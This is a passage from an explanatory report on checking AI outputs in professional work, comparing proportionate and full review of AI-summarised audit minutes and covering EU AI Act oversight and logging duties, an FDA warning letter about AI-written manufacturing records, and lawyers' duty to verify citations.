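The firm would have to get at least 26 of the 60 deficient summaries into the riskiest tenth to do as well as it would by treating all summaries equally. That may be difficult when the errors are omissions. It is often easier to tell where an error would do the most harm, such as at a client that is close to running out of money. Even if errors are no more likely there, the firm has a good reason to read those minutes in full.

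Proportionate review also requires test results to justify it, which universal review does not. If two specialists each spend eight hours on every set of minutes, 300 test cases take 4,800 hours. A firm with 2,000 audits a year would need 16,000 hours to read all the minutes, but only 6,800 for the tests and a one-hour review of each summary. A firm with 200 audits would need 1,600 hours to read everything and 5,000 for testing and summary review. The break-even point is about 690 audits a year. Small firms could share the testing, and the FRC accepts that third-party assurance can be valuable, although a firm may still want to test the tool for its own use.

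The better choice therefore depends mainly on how much work a check takes and what harm an undetected error would do. Every citation in a court filing should clearly be checked, since a lawyer can read the cited part of a judgment fairly quickly and a single false citation can lose the client the case. Contract selection suits proportionate review because the old method also left most contracts unread. The minutes are a harder case because full reading takes a lot of work but is also the most reliable way to find an omission. The firm should keep full reading until it has strong test results for the version it uses.

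### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act will require logs and oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, but these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. EU lawmakers postponed the duties through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

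An audit firm's tool for summarising minutes is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the Act is a useful comparison because it combines proportionate review with a fixed rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule may be waived in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

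Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Awareness also seems unlikely to be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

The logging duty requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones whose logs must identify the people who verified the results, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the text. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the minimum without containing any evidence that someone reviewed an output.

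Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove they have done so. Better evidence includes the name of the reviewer, what they have authority to decide, when they must intervene, whom they escalate to, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

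The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs. If the minutes tool fell under this rule and the firm kept its logs for only six months, the log of a summary from March could be gone by the time the customer sued in November. IAPP adds that the period must suit the system's purpose, so an audit firm would have good reason to keep its logs longer.

### An AI agent in a drug factory

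The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was stricter with Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The company told inspectors in October 2025 that it had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. In the warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), dated 2 April, the FDA treated the company's failure to review these documents as a violation of ordinary manufacturing regulations. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

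AI was only one of the company's problems. The investigator also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The case is therefore weak evidence about how AI-written documents would work in a well-run factory.

It does show a limit of reviewing every output. The company had distributed drugs without process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Someone could have checked every sentence the agent wrote and still missed this. To catch it, they would have needed to start from the regulations and look for what the agent had left out.

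Elsewhere in the letter, the FDA takes a more proportionate approach to outside evidence. It criticises the company for relying on its suppliers' test certificates without establishing, at appropriate intervals, that the suppliers' tests were reliable. This implies that a manufacturer that had established this could rely on the certificates to some extent, though it would still have to test the identity of each ingredient. The FDA offers no similar route for AI-written documents. One reason to treat them more strictly is that a wrong specification can affect every batch made from it. Reading every specification is also more likely to be practical, because a specification needs review only when someone writes or changes it, whereas ingredients need testing lot after lot.

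### What counts as evidence of review

Lawyers must also check every item, since the US appeals court's decision in *Whiting* requires them to personally read and verify each citation they file. The court can look up the citations itself, so it can find a false one without a log of the lawyer's work. A careful log might help the lawyer explain the mistake, but it wouldn't make the false citation acceptable.

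An audit inspector, by contrast, can't tell from the four-page summary alone what it omits. In the FRC's example, the auditor records in the audit file that they used the tool and how its output affected their further work and conclusions. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation about the tool centrally.

| Source of the duty or guidance | Evidence of review | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
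| EU AI Act, for most high-risk systems | Competent people with authority to intervene, and logs of the system's operation | The overseers accept everything. |
| FDA letter to Purolea | Clearance by an authorised member of the quality unit | The person signs after a quick glance. |
| Court's decision in *Whiting* | Citations that are real and support the lawyer's claims | The filing leaves out a judgment that limits the rule. |
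| FRC example of board minutes | A note in the audit file on how the auditor used the tool | The auditor skimmed the minutes and missed the threat to sue. |

None of these sources requires a firm to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest by requiring high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively", but it sets no catch rate or other test of effectiveness. The technical standards that might have defined the term more precisely are among those delayed. Until they appear, a firm that wants to show its oversight is effective could plant errors in its outputs and report how many its reviewers find.
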